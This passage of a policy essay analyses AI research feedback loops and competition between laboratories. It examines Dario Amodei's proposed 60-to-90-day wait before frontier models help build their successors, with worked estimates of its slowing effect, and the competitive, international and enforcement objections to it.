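Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large differences in power. Suppose two laboratories have equal staff and chips and learn nothing from each other, but one has twice the algorithmic efficiency of the other. Whether the gap between them widens depends on whether the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In the earlier invented example with a loop strength of 0.5, the leader's efficiency grows 16 per cent more slowly than the follower's because the leader has already used up more of the easy improvements, so the gap closes. With a loop strength of 1.2, the leader's efficiency grows 7 per cent faster and the gap widens.

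A lead of the same length can also matter more when progress is faster. A three-month lead amounts to 3.5 ECI points when scores rise by 14 points a year, and 7 points when they rise by 28.

Laboratories learn from each other through published papers, open models, distillation and staff who change employers. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which suggests he thinks rivals could gain a lot from both. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report had a similar purpose.

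Public scores don't show any developer gaining a lasting lead. For example, OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's November record within days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On one index, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra, which was then about two months old.

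Others expect the gap between developers to widen. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other developers will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The lead could also be growing without showing up in public scores, which leave out unreleased models. A laboratory can use an unreleased model for its own research while outsiders have no outputs to distil. If the best models stay internal for longer, distillation will do less to close the gap.

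### A wait between models

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal limit on the speed of this feedback. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the wait would apply to much more capable models, that safety work would be exempt, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

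If a laboratory needs 180 days to get from one model to the next, a 75-day wait that stops all work on the next model lengthens the cycle to 255 days. The number of cycles a year then falls by 29 per cent, from 2.03 to 1.43.

But Amodei's proposal restricts only the new model, so people and older models could continue the research. If research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the laboratory does 50 days' worth of new-model work during the 75-day delay. The delay therefore adds 25 days to the cycle, which then takes 205 days, and the number of cycles falls by only 12 per cent. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces the number by less than 3 per cent.

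| Days per cycle without a wait | Reduction in cycles if all work waits | Reduction if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 29% | 12% |
| 90 | 45% | 22% |
| 60 | 56% | 29% |

A fixed wait therefore slows progress more as cycles get shorter. This is useful if the main worry is, as Rodriguez describes, that each cycle leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next. The laboratory would have at least 75 days for those checks, however quickly it worked.

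Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is closer to the delayed neutrons in the Chicago reactor, because it slows each round of feedback without changing the loop strength. A control rod, by contrast, absorbs neutrons and can bring the reaction below its threshold. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of three months, adding 75 days lowers a small lead's maximum growth over a year from about fivefold to about 2.4-fold. Below the threshold, the wait, like any fixed delay, wouldn't change the long-run growth rate.

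### Would the delay be worth it?

Amodei argued in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His proposed wait would gain that time slowly. In the example where older models keep working, each cycle gains 25 days, so gaining a full year would take about 15 cycles. It would take about five if all work stopped.

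The benefit also depends on what companies do with the time. Anthropic says that postponing its next model let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is evidence that a delay can free people for safety work, though the total doesn't show how many of the problems were serious.

The most obvious difficulty with a deliberate delay is that rivals may not wait. Suppose a rival is nine months behind, also takes 180 days per cycle and never waits. If all the leader's work stops during each wait, the rival catches up in about two and a half years. If the leader's older models keep working, catching up takes about six years. A rival three months behind would need about ten months in the first case and two years in the second. An American law could make every American laboratory wait, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

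International agreement looks unlikely for now. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. According to Alberto, after Amodei's September essay President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants to protect the American lead with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

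Some critics want much more than a wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who is proposing a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Zvi finds no explanation for that last belief in the essay and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country.

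Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the plan gives officials too much power and lets the leading companies write rules that keep competitors out. Diario TI reports that the law would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection, but a company that grew large enough to compete at the frontier would still be covered.

If the rule covers only much more capable models, a company could avoid the wait by advancing in smaller steps. The exemption for safety work could also let some of the feedback continue, since a model that grades answers for safety may produce training data that makes its successor more capable. Inspectors would need to see which models did which work. Amodei wants outside evaluators in every frontier company to do this kind of checking, but Zvi reports that the laboratories that promised employee-like access aren't providing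 all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property.
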